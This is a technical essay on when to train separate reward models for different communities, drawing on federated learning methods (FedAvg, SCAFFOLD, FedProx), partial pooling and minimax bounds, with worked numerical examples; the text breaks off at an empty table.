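# When to Train Separate Reward Models for Different Communities

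## Reward models, federated learning and the choice to be made

A reward model scores answers, giving higher scores to those people prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually they pool everybody's comparisons and train a single reward model, which works well enough while people broadly agree about which answers are better. When preferences differ between communities (sets of people identified in advance, for instance by country, membership or demographic group), a developer has to choose between one reward model for everyone, one for each community, and several arrangements in between.

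Both ends of that range have a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that ignoring differences between people can bias the reward estimates and produce language models that fit their intended population poorly. Separate models avoid blending different communities' preferences, but each learns from fewer people. Much of what researchers know about this trade-off comes from federated learning, a branch of machine learning in which the training data stay with their owners.

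### How a reward model learns

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. To turn such labels into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

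where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

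The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far higher than the rejected one, about 0.69 when the scores are equal, and keeps growing as the rejected answer's lead increases. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their reward model by taking a language model that could already summarise and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses the same loss to train its reward models.

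*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every answer's score on a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the resulting language model. Only the differences between those scores matter, so a score of 2 from one community's reward model is not directly comparable to a score of 2 from another's.

In the next stage, the language model trains to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, this objective has an exact solution:

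π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The probability of giving answer y to prompt x is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The larger β is, the less the reward matters and the closer the model stays to the reference.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

Different communities tend to give opposite labels to a contested pair of answers. If 60% of the labels favour answer A and 40% favour B, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where d is the score gap r(A) − r(B). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 50/50 the best gap is zero. A single model therefore either ranks the majority's answer higher or scores the two answers equally. If one community gave all the A labels and another gave all the B labels, the pooled ranking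 is wrong for every member of the smaller community. Two group reward models would each have learned a large gap, in opposite directions.

The next stage can make this much worse. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give A or B. With β = 1, the solution above reproduces the 60/40 split. But Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, which raises the odds of A to 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to one. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but a narrow majority among labellers can still become near-unanimity in what users read.

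When there are more than two possible answers, pooled training acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and a model free to give any score to any answer, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer. They give the example of an imaginary college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. It learns this even though the majority gains a little and poorer students lose a lot, because comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

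In practice, reward models tend to favour one answer decisively even where people are split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The reward models tested gave these pairs score gaps much like those for pairs on which people agreed, even after training on every individual label instead of the majority vote. The calculation above lets the model fit each pair separately, but a real network must predict from the text alone which pairs will split people, and the usual training evidently does not enable it to do so.

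### Noise, different prompts and opposite labels

Some of this disagreement is noise from people who misread, hurry, or answer without having a view, and that noise is not a reason to train separate models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should test for it before personalising, by checking whether people give the same answer later or when the question is worded differently. In their experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on one community's noise would learn it, with less data to average it out.

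Communities may also differ in what they ask. If one mostly wants help with tax forms and another mostly wants bedtime stories, their data look very different, but they might agree about every pair of responses if they saw the same ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that a single global model may be appropriate in this case, since the rule that links inputs to labels is the same for everyone.

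Opposite labels on the same pair are the hard case. The survey says some form of personalisation may be essential for them, but the cause of the disagreement still matters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, in which case the remedy is a better instruction. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the disagreements they sampled to prompts that left the task unclear, and a clarifying question might settle some of those. The most common cause in their sample was verbosity, at 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other. That is a real difference in taste, but perhaps not one many people would count among a community's values.

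### Federated learning and FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with phones in mind. What people type and photograph makes excellent training data, but much of it is private. Their solution was to leave the data where they were and send the model out instead. Each data holder is a client, which may be a person, a device or an organisation, and a central server coordinates them. The standard method, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), proceeds in rounds:

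1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, the single model that everyone is training together.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data, making one or more passes through them.
3. Each client sends back its trained copy and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the copies, weighting each by the client's share of the examples, and the next round begins.

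In symbols, the new global model is Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is client k's trained copy, nₖ its number of examples and n the total. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always work well. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the result was poor, but when both had started from the same values, the average performed better than either network. FedAvg gives all clients the same starting values in every round. Because the average is weighted by number of examples, a client with ten times as much data counts ten times as much, so communities with less data have less influence on the global model.

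Researchers in federated learning met the problem of unlike groups almost at once. Engineers in a data centre can shuffle the examples so that every batch resembles the whole, but the data on a phone reflect one person. McMahan and colleagues listed differences in the content and amount of clients' data among the defining properties of the setting, and tested their effect. They divided images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, once at random and once so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With the same settings, the FedAvg algorithm needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the shuffled data and 229 on the sorted data. But differences between clients did not always slow training. In a second task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare, training took 41 rounds when each client held the lines of one speaking role and 192 when the lines were shuffled.

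In the digit test, though, the clients agreed about the right answer, and with preference data they may not. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies FedAvg to preferences, with each user as a client, and observes that both prompts and preferences vary between clients, so each client's training moves towards a different optimum. Part of the damage comes from client drift, the error that arises when clients take many local steps towards their own optima before averaging, and part comes from the disagreement itself. A developer who already holds all the comparisons on one server avoids the logistics of federated training but has the same statistical problem, with communities in place of clients.

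### The range of designs

How much to separate depends on how much data each group has and on heterogeneity, meaning how far the best models for different groups lie from one another. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, put the two into one comparison. Take a client with m₁ examples of its own, out of m examples held by everyone. Leaving out constants and a small confidence term, the excess error, over the best model for that client, is at most about

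- √(d/m₁) for a model trained on the client's own data;
- √(d/m) + disc for a global model.

Here d measures how flexible the model is, and disc, the discrepancy, is the largest difference, across all models of that type, between loss on the client's data and loss on the pooled data. Pooling shrinks the term that depends on sample size but adds a mismatch term, which more data from other people can't remove. Because these are upper limits on the error, they show which factors matter but not the exact point at which training separately becomes better. For keyboard models, where a user has hundreds of examples and d is in the millions, the limit for a purely local model is too loose to guarantee anything.

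Between the two ends lie several compromises.

| Design | Learned from everyone | Learned from one group |
|---|---|---|
| One global model | The whole model | Nothing |
| Global model with local fine-tuning | The starting point | Further training on the group's own data |
| Shared features with group-specific weights | Which features of an answer to measure | How much each feature counts, and in which direction |
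| One model per cluster | At most, who belongs with whom | A whole model, from people whose data look alike |
| Fully separate models | Nothing | A whole model |

The global model has more data to learn from. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that it can also serve people who have provided no data, and that staff can check a single model by hand before release. The survey also describes how to get some personalisation without a second model, by feeding information about the user into the global model along with the prompt.

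Local fine-tuning takes little computation and is popular, although Mansour and colleagues knew of no theoretical guarantee for it and warned that the extra training can erase what the model had learned. The design with shared features has a more explicit structure. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use one function for everybody to turn an answer into a list of numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights specific to a person or a group. If one of the numbers tracked length, a positive weight for one group and a negative weight for another would produce opposite rankings from the same list. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, similarly use everyone's data to learn what distinguishes two answers, and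 treat people as differing only over which answer is better.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe an alternative that needs no groups. It learns a collection of reward functions so that the share scoring A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. In the 60/40 example, three out of five functions would score A higher. The collection preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle which function should be used for which user.

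### Communities and clusters

A developer who wants groups can define them before looking at any preferences, for example by country or membership. Alternatively, an algorithm can form clusters of people whose data are similar, regardless of which community they belong to. One way to do this is to train several models and assign each person to the one with the lowest loss on that person's data. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2025) describes the general aim as K models for N clients, with K much smaller than N.

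A declared community has a name, and often institutions that a developer can consult, but its members may not agree with one another. The members of a cluster roughly agree, because the algorithm groups people with similar preferences, but they didn't choose to join it and nobody speaks for them. A cluster also may not capture the difference that the developer had in mind. Mansour and colleagues give the example of trying to sort users of a face-recognition system by gender, where a naive method might instead sort them by whether their photos were taken indoors or outdoors. People often disagree about verbosity, so an algorithm that clusters preference data could easily separate people who like long answers from people who don't.

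### The Reddit TL;DR comparisons

Several experiments on this question use the same public data, which Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI. Paid workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries, and the training set holds 64,832 such comparisons. The data identify the worker behind each label, so researchers can treat workers as clients, as Kim and colleagues did with 34 of them. The workers are an imperfect stand-in for communities. OpenAI trained them to agree with its own researchers and dismissed the weakest performers, which must have removed some real differences of opinion. Most pairs have only one label, and only 10 to 20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool, so researchers can seldom see opposite labels on the same pair. Workers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the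 time.

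## Three groups estimating an average: the sample size at which separation pays

The limits that Mansour and colleagues proved are too loose to show how much data a group needs before it should have its own model. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) gives an exact answer for a much simpler task, in which each group wants to estimate the average of some quantity among its own members. The motivating example is a set of hospitals that each want to know how well a procedure works on their own patients.

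The noise is the variance of a single sample around its group's true average, which the paper's examples set to 10. The variance between groups is how much the true averages themselves vary, which the examples set to 1. A group's error is the expected squared difference between its estimate and its own true average.

### Alone or in a pool

A group that averages its own n samples has an error of noise/n, here 10/n.

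Now let M groups with n samples each share one estimate, the average of all Mn samples. The sampling error falls to 10/(Mn), but the estimate now aims at the average of the M groups and misses any particular group's average. That group's own average has lost a share (M−1)/M of the weight, and each of the M−1 others has gained 1/M. The expected squared miss is therefore the variance between groups times ((M−1)/M)² + (M−1)/M², which simplifies to (M−1)/M. Altogether:

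error in the pool = 10/(Mn) + 1 × (M−1)/M

Subtracting the error alone gives

error in the pool − error alone = (M−1)/M × (1 − 10/n)

The first factor is always positive, so the second decides the matter. Below 10 samples per group the pool is better, above 10 separate estimates are better, and at exactly 10 the error is 1 either way. In general the crossover is at

n = noise / variance between groups

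The threshold sample size doesn't depend on the number of groups, M. Adding groups to the pool reduces the noise, but it also dilutes the group's own weight in the same proportion. M affects only how much the group gains or loses by pooling.

The paper's figures are consistent with this. When three groups have 5 samples each, a group's error is 2 if it stays alone, 1.5 if it joins one other group, and 1.3 if it joins both. With 25 samples each, the errors are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so each added partner increases the error.

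The same rule holds for linear regression when there are many more samples than coefficients, except that the noise is multiplied by the number of coefficients and the variance between groups is summed over them. If there are 20 coefficients on the same scale and the groups differ in only one, with a variance of 1, the crossover moves from 10 samples to 200, because a separate model has to relearn the 19 coefficients that all the groups share.

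These are averages over many possible groups, and Donahue and Kleinberg warn that a group whose true average lies far from the rest may fare much worse than its expected error. In a very large pool, a group at distance δ from the overall average has an error of about δ², so its own crossover is at 10/δ² samples. A group 3 units away should leave the pool once it has two samples, while a group half a unit away should stay until it has 40. However, a group with only two samples has no good way to tell how far it is from the overall average.

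### Groups of unequal size

Suppose two groups have 5 samples each and a third has 25. A pooled estimate counts every sample equally, as FedAvg does, so the large group has most of the weight. Donahue and Kleinberg compute these errors:

| Arrangement | Small groups | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 each | 0.40 |
| Small groups together, large group alone | 1.50 each | 0.40 |
| One small group with the large one | 1.72 in the pool, 2.00 outside | 0.39 |
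| All three together | 1.55 each | 0.41 |

The small groups do best when pooled only with each other. Adding the large group would cut their sampling error from 1.0 to about 0.3 but raise their mismatch error from 0.5 to almost 1.3. With 25 of the 35 samples, the large group would pull the estimate close to its own average, and the expected squared distance between two groups' averages is 2 because both vary. In a pool of many equally sized groups, the mismatch error never exceeds 1. For a community with few labels, a pool dominated by one big community is therefore riskier than a pool of many small ones.

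The large group also has little reason to pool with the small ones. Pooling with both raises its error slightly. Pooling with just one would lower its error by a hundredth, but that group would prefer to pool with the other small group. The paper models this as a game in which groups can join and leave pools, and the only stable outcome is that the two small groups pool and the large group stays out.

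### Partial pooling

A group does not have to choose between the shared estimate and its own. It can mix them, giving weight w to its own estimate and 1−w to the shared one. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it shrinks each group's estimate towards the common one. When all groups are the same size, Donahue and Kleinberg's formula for the best weight simplifies to

w = n / (n + noise/variance between groups) = n / (n + 10)

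The crossover at 10 samples thus becomes the point at which a group should trust the two estimates equally. For three groups, the formulas give these errors:

| Samples per group | Alone | Shared estimate | Best mix | Weight on own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

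The mix is better than both alternatives in every row. It helps most near the crossover, and by 100 samples a group gains almost nothing from the others.

Partial pooling also removes most of the conflict between large and small groups. In another of the paper's examples, three groups have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. Using only their own samples, the small groups would each have an error of 0.333 and the large group 0.033. A single shared estimate for all four would raise these errors to about 1.48 and 0.097. If each group instead mixes the shared estimate with its own in the best proportion, the errors fall to 0.280 and 0.0326, slightly lower than each group would get alone. The small groups would do only slightly better, at 0.278, if they left the large one out of the pool.

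Even that disappears if each group can weight every other group's estimate separately, which lets a small community use a large one's data without adopting its estimate. The errors are then 0.269 and 0.0325, and no group could do better in a smaller pool. For the groups with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the same method gives the small groups an error of 0.99 and the large one 0.34, well below anything in the table of arrangements.

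To set the weights, a developer needs the ratio of noise to between-group variance, and any estimate of that variance from only three groups will be poor. Partial pooling is still a standard remedy. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, that neither complete pooling nor a separate model for every unit is generally adequate, and they recommend shrinking a unit's estimate more when its data are few or noisy.

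In *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026) provide good evidence from a setting close to reward modelling, in which retail chains estimate what customers at each shop prefer. They use the multinomial logit, a model of choice among several products that reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. The model's loss is not quadratic, so the error no longer splits exactly into noise and mismatch, and a weight calculated as if it did can move a shop's estimate too far towards the chain's average. They therefore propose a more cautious weight, which moves the estimate only halfway to that average at the point where the simple calculation first recommends full pooling.

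Bekci and colleagues used data from several hundred shops of a European clothing retailer to rank products by predicted revenue, then measured how much of the actual revenue the top-ranked products brought in. Partial pooling captured 2.6 percentage points more than separate models and 3.1 more than one pooled model, and it beat each of them in over 80% of cases. Separate and pooled models differed by only half a point on average, which suggests that this retailer was near the crossover, where partial pooling helps most.

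### The minimax threshold

Averages are a very simple thing to learn. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of models. Let m be the number of clients, nᵢ the number of samples that client i has, and N the total. Write wᵢ for the parameters of the model that would be best for client i, and w̄ for the average of these, weighted by sample size. Their measure of heterogeneity is

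R² = Σ (nᵢ/N) ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

or the average squared distance between the clients' best models and the centre. If clients have roughly equal amounts of data, then up to constant factors:

- FedAvg has an error of at most 1/N + R².
- Training each client's model separately has an error of at most m/N.
- No method can guarantee an error below 1/N + min(R², m/N).

Error here means the loss beyond that of the client's own best model. The last line is a minimax, or worst-case, bound. For any method a developer picks, there is some problem with this R² on which the method's error is at least that large.

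The threshold is R² = m/N. FedAvg attains the bound when R² is below the threshold, and separate training attains it when R² is above. Since m/N is one over the number of samples per client, this is Donahue and Kleinberg's crossover with the noise treated as a constant. For fifty clients with 200 samples each, the threshold is 50/10,000, or 0.005. With 2,000 samples each, it falls to 0.0005, so smaller differences justify separate models.

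Partial pooling beat both simple methods in every row of the table above, even though one of them is always optimal in the minimax sense, because a minimax result of this kind ignores constant factors. With very many equal groups, the best mix in the averaging problem has an error of ab/(a+b), where a is the variance between groups and b is noise/n. This is never less than half of the smaller of a and b, so the mix can at best halve the error. That could still matter to a community, which would need twice as many samples to halve its error alone. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

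They also analysed a softer form of pooling, in which each client trains its own model with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from a shared model. With λ at zero this is separate training, and as λ grows it approaches a single global model. They suspected that this method was also optimal but could not prove it. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) proved it for clients with equal amounts of data in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*. Below the threshold a large λ attains the bound, and above it a small λ does. A developer can therefore cover the whole range with one method by tuning λ.

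### Clusters and neural networks

R² measures distance from a single centre, so it cannot distinguish communities that are scattered evenly from communities that fall into two camps. For example, suppose 100 groups have 20 samples each, and the true average is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The variance between groups is 1 and the noise is still 10, so the crossover is at 10 samples and the groups should separate. Each group then has an error of 0.5, compared with about 1 for a single pool. But one estimate per camp would have an error of 0.01. This is consistent with the theorem because the worst case has no such camps. A developer who finds R² above the threshold should therefore look for clusters before training a model for every community.

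*Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) covers this middle ground with a theoretical analysis of K models that serve a larger number of clients. It splits the error into one part from the mismatch between the K models and what each client needs, and another from limited data. The first part depends on the most a client's loss can rise when it uses another client's best model.

Measuring heterogeneity by loss has a further advantage for neural networks. Two networks can have very different parameters but give similar answers, so a large R² between them may mean little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unnatural for such models. Their theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss does not have that shape.

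Yu and colleagues tested their method on neural networks. When they divided images of handwritten digits among clients with fairly similar data, a network with five convolutional layers reached 76% accuracy with separate training, 94% with one global model, and between 91% and 94% with soft pooling, as the theory predicts when clients' data are similar. But the clients agreed about the right answer, as they did in McMahan and colleagues' digit test. Their simulation with logistic regression, a simple convex model, is closer to a disagreement about values because every client had its own rule for turning inputs into labels. The final error was lower with a strong pull towards the shared model when the rules were similar, and with a weak pull when they were far apart.

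### From averages to contested pairs

The theory quite closely fits a reward model in which the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, which turns a list of features into a score. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then σ(w·x), where x is the difference between the two answers' features and w is the vector of weights. This is logistic regression, the problem Chen and colleagues used to build their lower bound. If the developer trains the whole network, as is common, the theory is only a guide.

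*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) confirms that the basic trade-off between pooling and separation remains for reward models. However, while every sample in the averaging problem carries information about how a group differs from the others, only contested pairs do so in preference data. If two communities both prefer the correct answer to the wrong one, a thousand such pairs will help a reward model recognise correct answers, but won't show whether the communities need separate models.

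The threshold can be roughly calculated for one type of contested pair, say a blunt answer against a tactful one, on which opinion overall is evenly split. The score gap that a developer estimates from n labels has a sampling variance of about 4/n. If the true gap varies between communities with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical community splits 62 to 38 one way or the other. The variance between communities is then 0.25, and the crossover, where the two variances are equal, is at 4/0.25 = 16 labels. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a typical split is 55 to 45 and the crossover is at 100 labels. These counts include only labels on that type of pair. If only one pair in twenty is of this type, the community needs 320 pairs in the first case and 2,000 in the second. These totals cover only learning how the community differs, and a fully separate model must also learn everything that the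 communities have in common.

The mix of pairs therefore matters as well as their number. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) proves that the accuracy of a learned preference depends on how well the data cover each dimension of the parameter space. A community could label 10,000 pairs and reveal nothing about its taste for bluntness if the two answers in each pair were equally blunt. Adding data from similar users can fill such gaps, but it introduces some bias because those users' preferences may differ from the community's.

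### Training both and comparing

Nobody knows R² in advance, but developers don't need it for tasks with labels. Chen and colleagues propose training both the global model and the separate models, measuring their error on held-out data, and using whichever does better. This rule is optimal up to constant factors under the theorem's assumptions. It suits preference data well because a developer can hold out some pairs from each community and check how often each model predicts the choice. Given the results on partial pooling, a softly pooled model should be a third candidate.

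The comparison should be made for each community, because an average can hide a large error in a small one. Chen and colleagues note that when the average error is weighted by sample size, a client with 2% of the data could have up to 50 times the average error. But small communities have few pairs to spare for testing. With 100 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a three-point difference between two models could easily be chance. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about one point. Testing both models on the same pairs helps somewhat, because any luck in the choice of pairs affects both.

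Uncontested pairs can also hide a large difference in accuracy on contested ones. Imagine that 10% of a community's pairs are contested. The global model predicts 75% of the uncontested pairs correctly but only 30% of the contested ones, for an overall accuracy of 70.5%. The community's own model, trained on less data, predicts 70% of the uncontested pairs and 65% of the contested ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 69.5%. The global model wins under the simple rule, even though it gets 70% of the contested pairs wrong. A developer should therefore report accuracy on contested pairs separately. To identify them, several communities must label the same pairs, which is rare in data such as the Reddit TL;DR comparisons.

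## SCAFFOLD: separating client drift from real disagreement

Comparing a global model with separate models is a fair test only if the global model is as good as a shared model can be. A global model trained with FedAvg may fall short because of client drift. Each client trains its own copy towards its own optimum, and the average of these copies can differ from the best shared model. A developer who overlooks this may attribute the resulting errors to disagreement between communities and train separate models unnecessarily.

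### Two clients and one parameter

Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter x. Client 1's loss is ½x², which is lowest at 0. Client 2's loss is ½ × 3(x − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The losses have curvatures of 1 and 3, which set how fast each rises away from its optimum. The slope of the average loss is (x + 3(x − 1))/2, which is zero at x = 0.75. This best shared value is closer to client 2's optimum because moving the same distance from the optimum raises client 2's loss more.

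With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step multiplies client 1's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and client 2's by 0.7. After K local steps, the clients have therefore covered these shares of the distance:

s₁ = 1 − 0.9^K and s₂ = 1 − 0.7^K

Client 1 has moved by −s₁x and client 2 by s₂(1 − x). FedAvg averages the two moves, so it comes to rest where they cancel out:

x = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

With one local step per round, this is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is correct. With ten steps, it is 0.97/1.62, or about 0.60. As the number of local steps grows, both shares approach 1 and the result tends to 0.5, the plain average of the two optima. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) derives the general formula for any number of clients and parameters.

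The error is not visible during training. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) shows that on problems like this one, local training settles in very few rounds. In the example, each round of ten steps removes 81% of the remaining distance to 0.60, so the loss soon levels off and training looks finished. Smaller steps reduce the error but remove the benefit of local training. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps per round, training settles at 0.73, but each round covers only 18% of the remaining distance, slightly less than a single step of size 0.1 would.

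In a reward model, the curvature of a community's loss depends partly on which pairs the community has labelled. If answers differ in bluntness in 30% of one community's pairs and 10% of another's, the first community's loss is roughly three times as curved along the bluntness direction. The best shared model gives every comparison equal weight, but with many local steps, FedAvg moves towards giving each community's optimum equal weight, even when it is based on few relevant comparisons.

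This error arises only when clients differ in both curvature and optimum. If both clients had a curvature of 2, FedAvg would settle at the correct answer, 0.5, for any number of local steps. If they had the same optimum, it would settle there, though perhaps slowly. For linear regression, *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* interprets different curvatures as clients having different inputs, and different optima as clients having different rules for labelling them. Two communities that disagreed completely, giving opposite labels to exactly the same pairs, would thus cause little or no error of this kind.

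### How SCAFFOLD corrects the local steps

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*, proposed a correction that lets clients take many local steps without settling in the wrong place. It uses control variates, which are running estimates of gradients. Client i keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the server keeps c, the average of these estimates over all clients. Each local step then becomes

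y ← y − η(gᵢ(y) − cᵢ + c)

where y is the client's copy of the model, η the step size and gᵢ(y) the client's gradient. Subtracting cᵢ removes the client's usual pull towards its own optimum, and adding c replaces it with the average pull of all clients. After its local steps, the client resets cᵢ to the average of the gradients it has just computed and sends the change to the server along with its model.

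At x = 0.75 in the example, client 1's gradient is 0.75 and client 2's is −0.75. Once the control variates match these values, c is zero and each client's corrected gradient is zero, so both clients stay at 0.75 however many steps they take. Under FedAvg, ten steps from the same point would take client 1 to 0.26 and client 2 to 0.99, for an average of 0.63.

The next table shows how the shared parameter changes from a starting value of 0, with a step size of 0.1. The control variates also start at 0, so SCAFFOLD's first round is the same as FedAvg's.

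| Round | One local step | FedAvg, ten steps | SCAFFOLD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem with FedAvg extends beyond examples like this. Even if every client takes part in every round and gradients contain no noise, FedAvg's error after R rounds on some strongly convex problems is at least proportional to G²/R², where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. An error that shrinks at this rate takes about ten times as many rounds to fall by a factor of 100. Their guarantee for SCAFFOLD does not depend on G. Without noise, SCAFFOLD's error on strongly convex problems shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, however different the clients are.

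The main experiment measured how many rounds logistic regression needed to reach 50% accuracy on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided among 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round. When the data were sorted by character and clients took 25 local steps per round, SCAFFOLD needed 152 rounds and FedAvg 428. A baseline with one step per round needed 317, so the extra local steps made FedAvg slower. With 100 local steps, SCAFFOLD needed 266 rounds and FedAvg more than 1,000. The gap narrowed quickly when the clients' data were more alike. With 10% of the data shuffled and 100 local steps, SCAFFOLD needed 11 rounds and FedAvg 18. In a preliminary test with a small neural network on sorted data, the best accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 80.1% for SCAFFOLD and 78.7% for FedAvg. As in the earlier digit tests, the correct labels were the same for every client, so these differences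 come from the training method.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, studied SCAFFOLD when clients estimate gradients from small random batches, as they do in practice. They proved that the number of gradients each client must compute falls in proportion to the number of clients, up to a limit. In their logistic regression test, accuracy improved up to 1,000 clients but no further at 10,000. SCAFFOLD removes the error due to differences between clients but leaves a small error due to random gradients. This remaining error shrinks as the step size falls or the number of clients grows, so a developer with five communities would have to rely mainly on smaller steps. Mangold and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit problems with very noisy gradients, which could matter for preference labels because they are often noisy.

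### Proximal penalties

A simpler remedy is to penalise each client for moving away from the global model. FedProx, the best-known method of this kind, adds (ρ/2)(y − x)² to the client's loss, where x is the model the server sent out. It needs no control variates, but it reduces the error without eliminating it. If both clients in the example fully minimise their penalised losses, the shared parameter settles at 0.60 when ρ is 1 and at 0.72 when ρ is 10. It approaches 0.75 only as ρ grows without limit. Raising ρ also slows progress, and at ρ = 10 each round covers only 16% of the remaining distance. In the EMNIST test with sorted data, FedProx had not reached 50% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, although Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty at 1 and acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

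The FedProx formula resembles the soft pooling that Chen and colleagues analysed, but FedProx averages the clients' models into one, so no client ends up with its own model.

### Drift in language models

Drift may matter less when developers fine-tune a large pretrained model. *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case in which the server averages the clients' models only once, after all local training is finished. This worked clearly worse than repeated averaging for small networks, but about as well for models with over a billion parameters and slightly better for a Llama model with 13 billion. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning changes a large model's parameters only a little, and gradients vary slowly in that small region, so clients compute nearly the same updates with or without frequent averaging. The tasks were text and image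 generation, though, and the result may not carry over to clients who give opposite labels.

Drift correction is also harder to apply to these models. *SDFLoRA* (2026) notes that most such methods assume clients train every parameter of identical models, whereas developers often train only small added matrices called LoRA adapters. *ILoRA* (2025) adapts SCAFFOLD's control variates to these adapters. In *RegionFed* (2026), which trained a language model of 60.5 million parameters to sort shopping queries into eight types, SCAFFOLD reached only 8.73% accuracy, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, while local fine-tuning reached 88.84%. The control variates of several clients had grown without bound. Training had broken down, so the low accuracy isn't evidence that the clients needed separate models.

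Wu and colleagues give slow federated training as one reason to group clients with similar preferences when training reward models. This reason is weak on its own, because drift correction might speed up training while keeping a single model.

### What remains when drift is gone

Removing drift leads to the best shared model, but the clients may still want different things. At 0.75 neither client in the example has what it wants, and *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) warns in the same spirit that a single global evaluator may be wrong for every client when their aims differ. The losses show how much of the problem each cause explains:

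| Model | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
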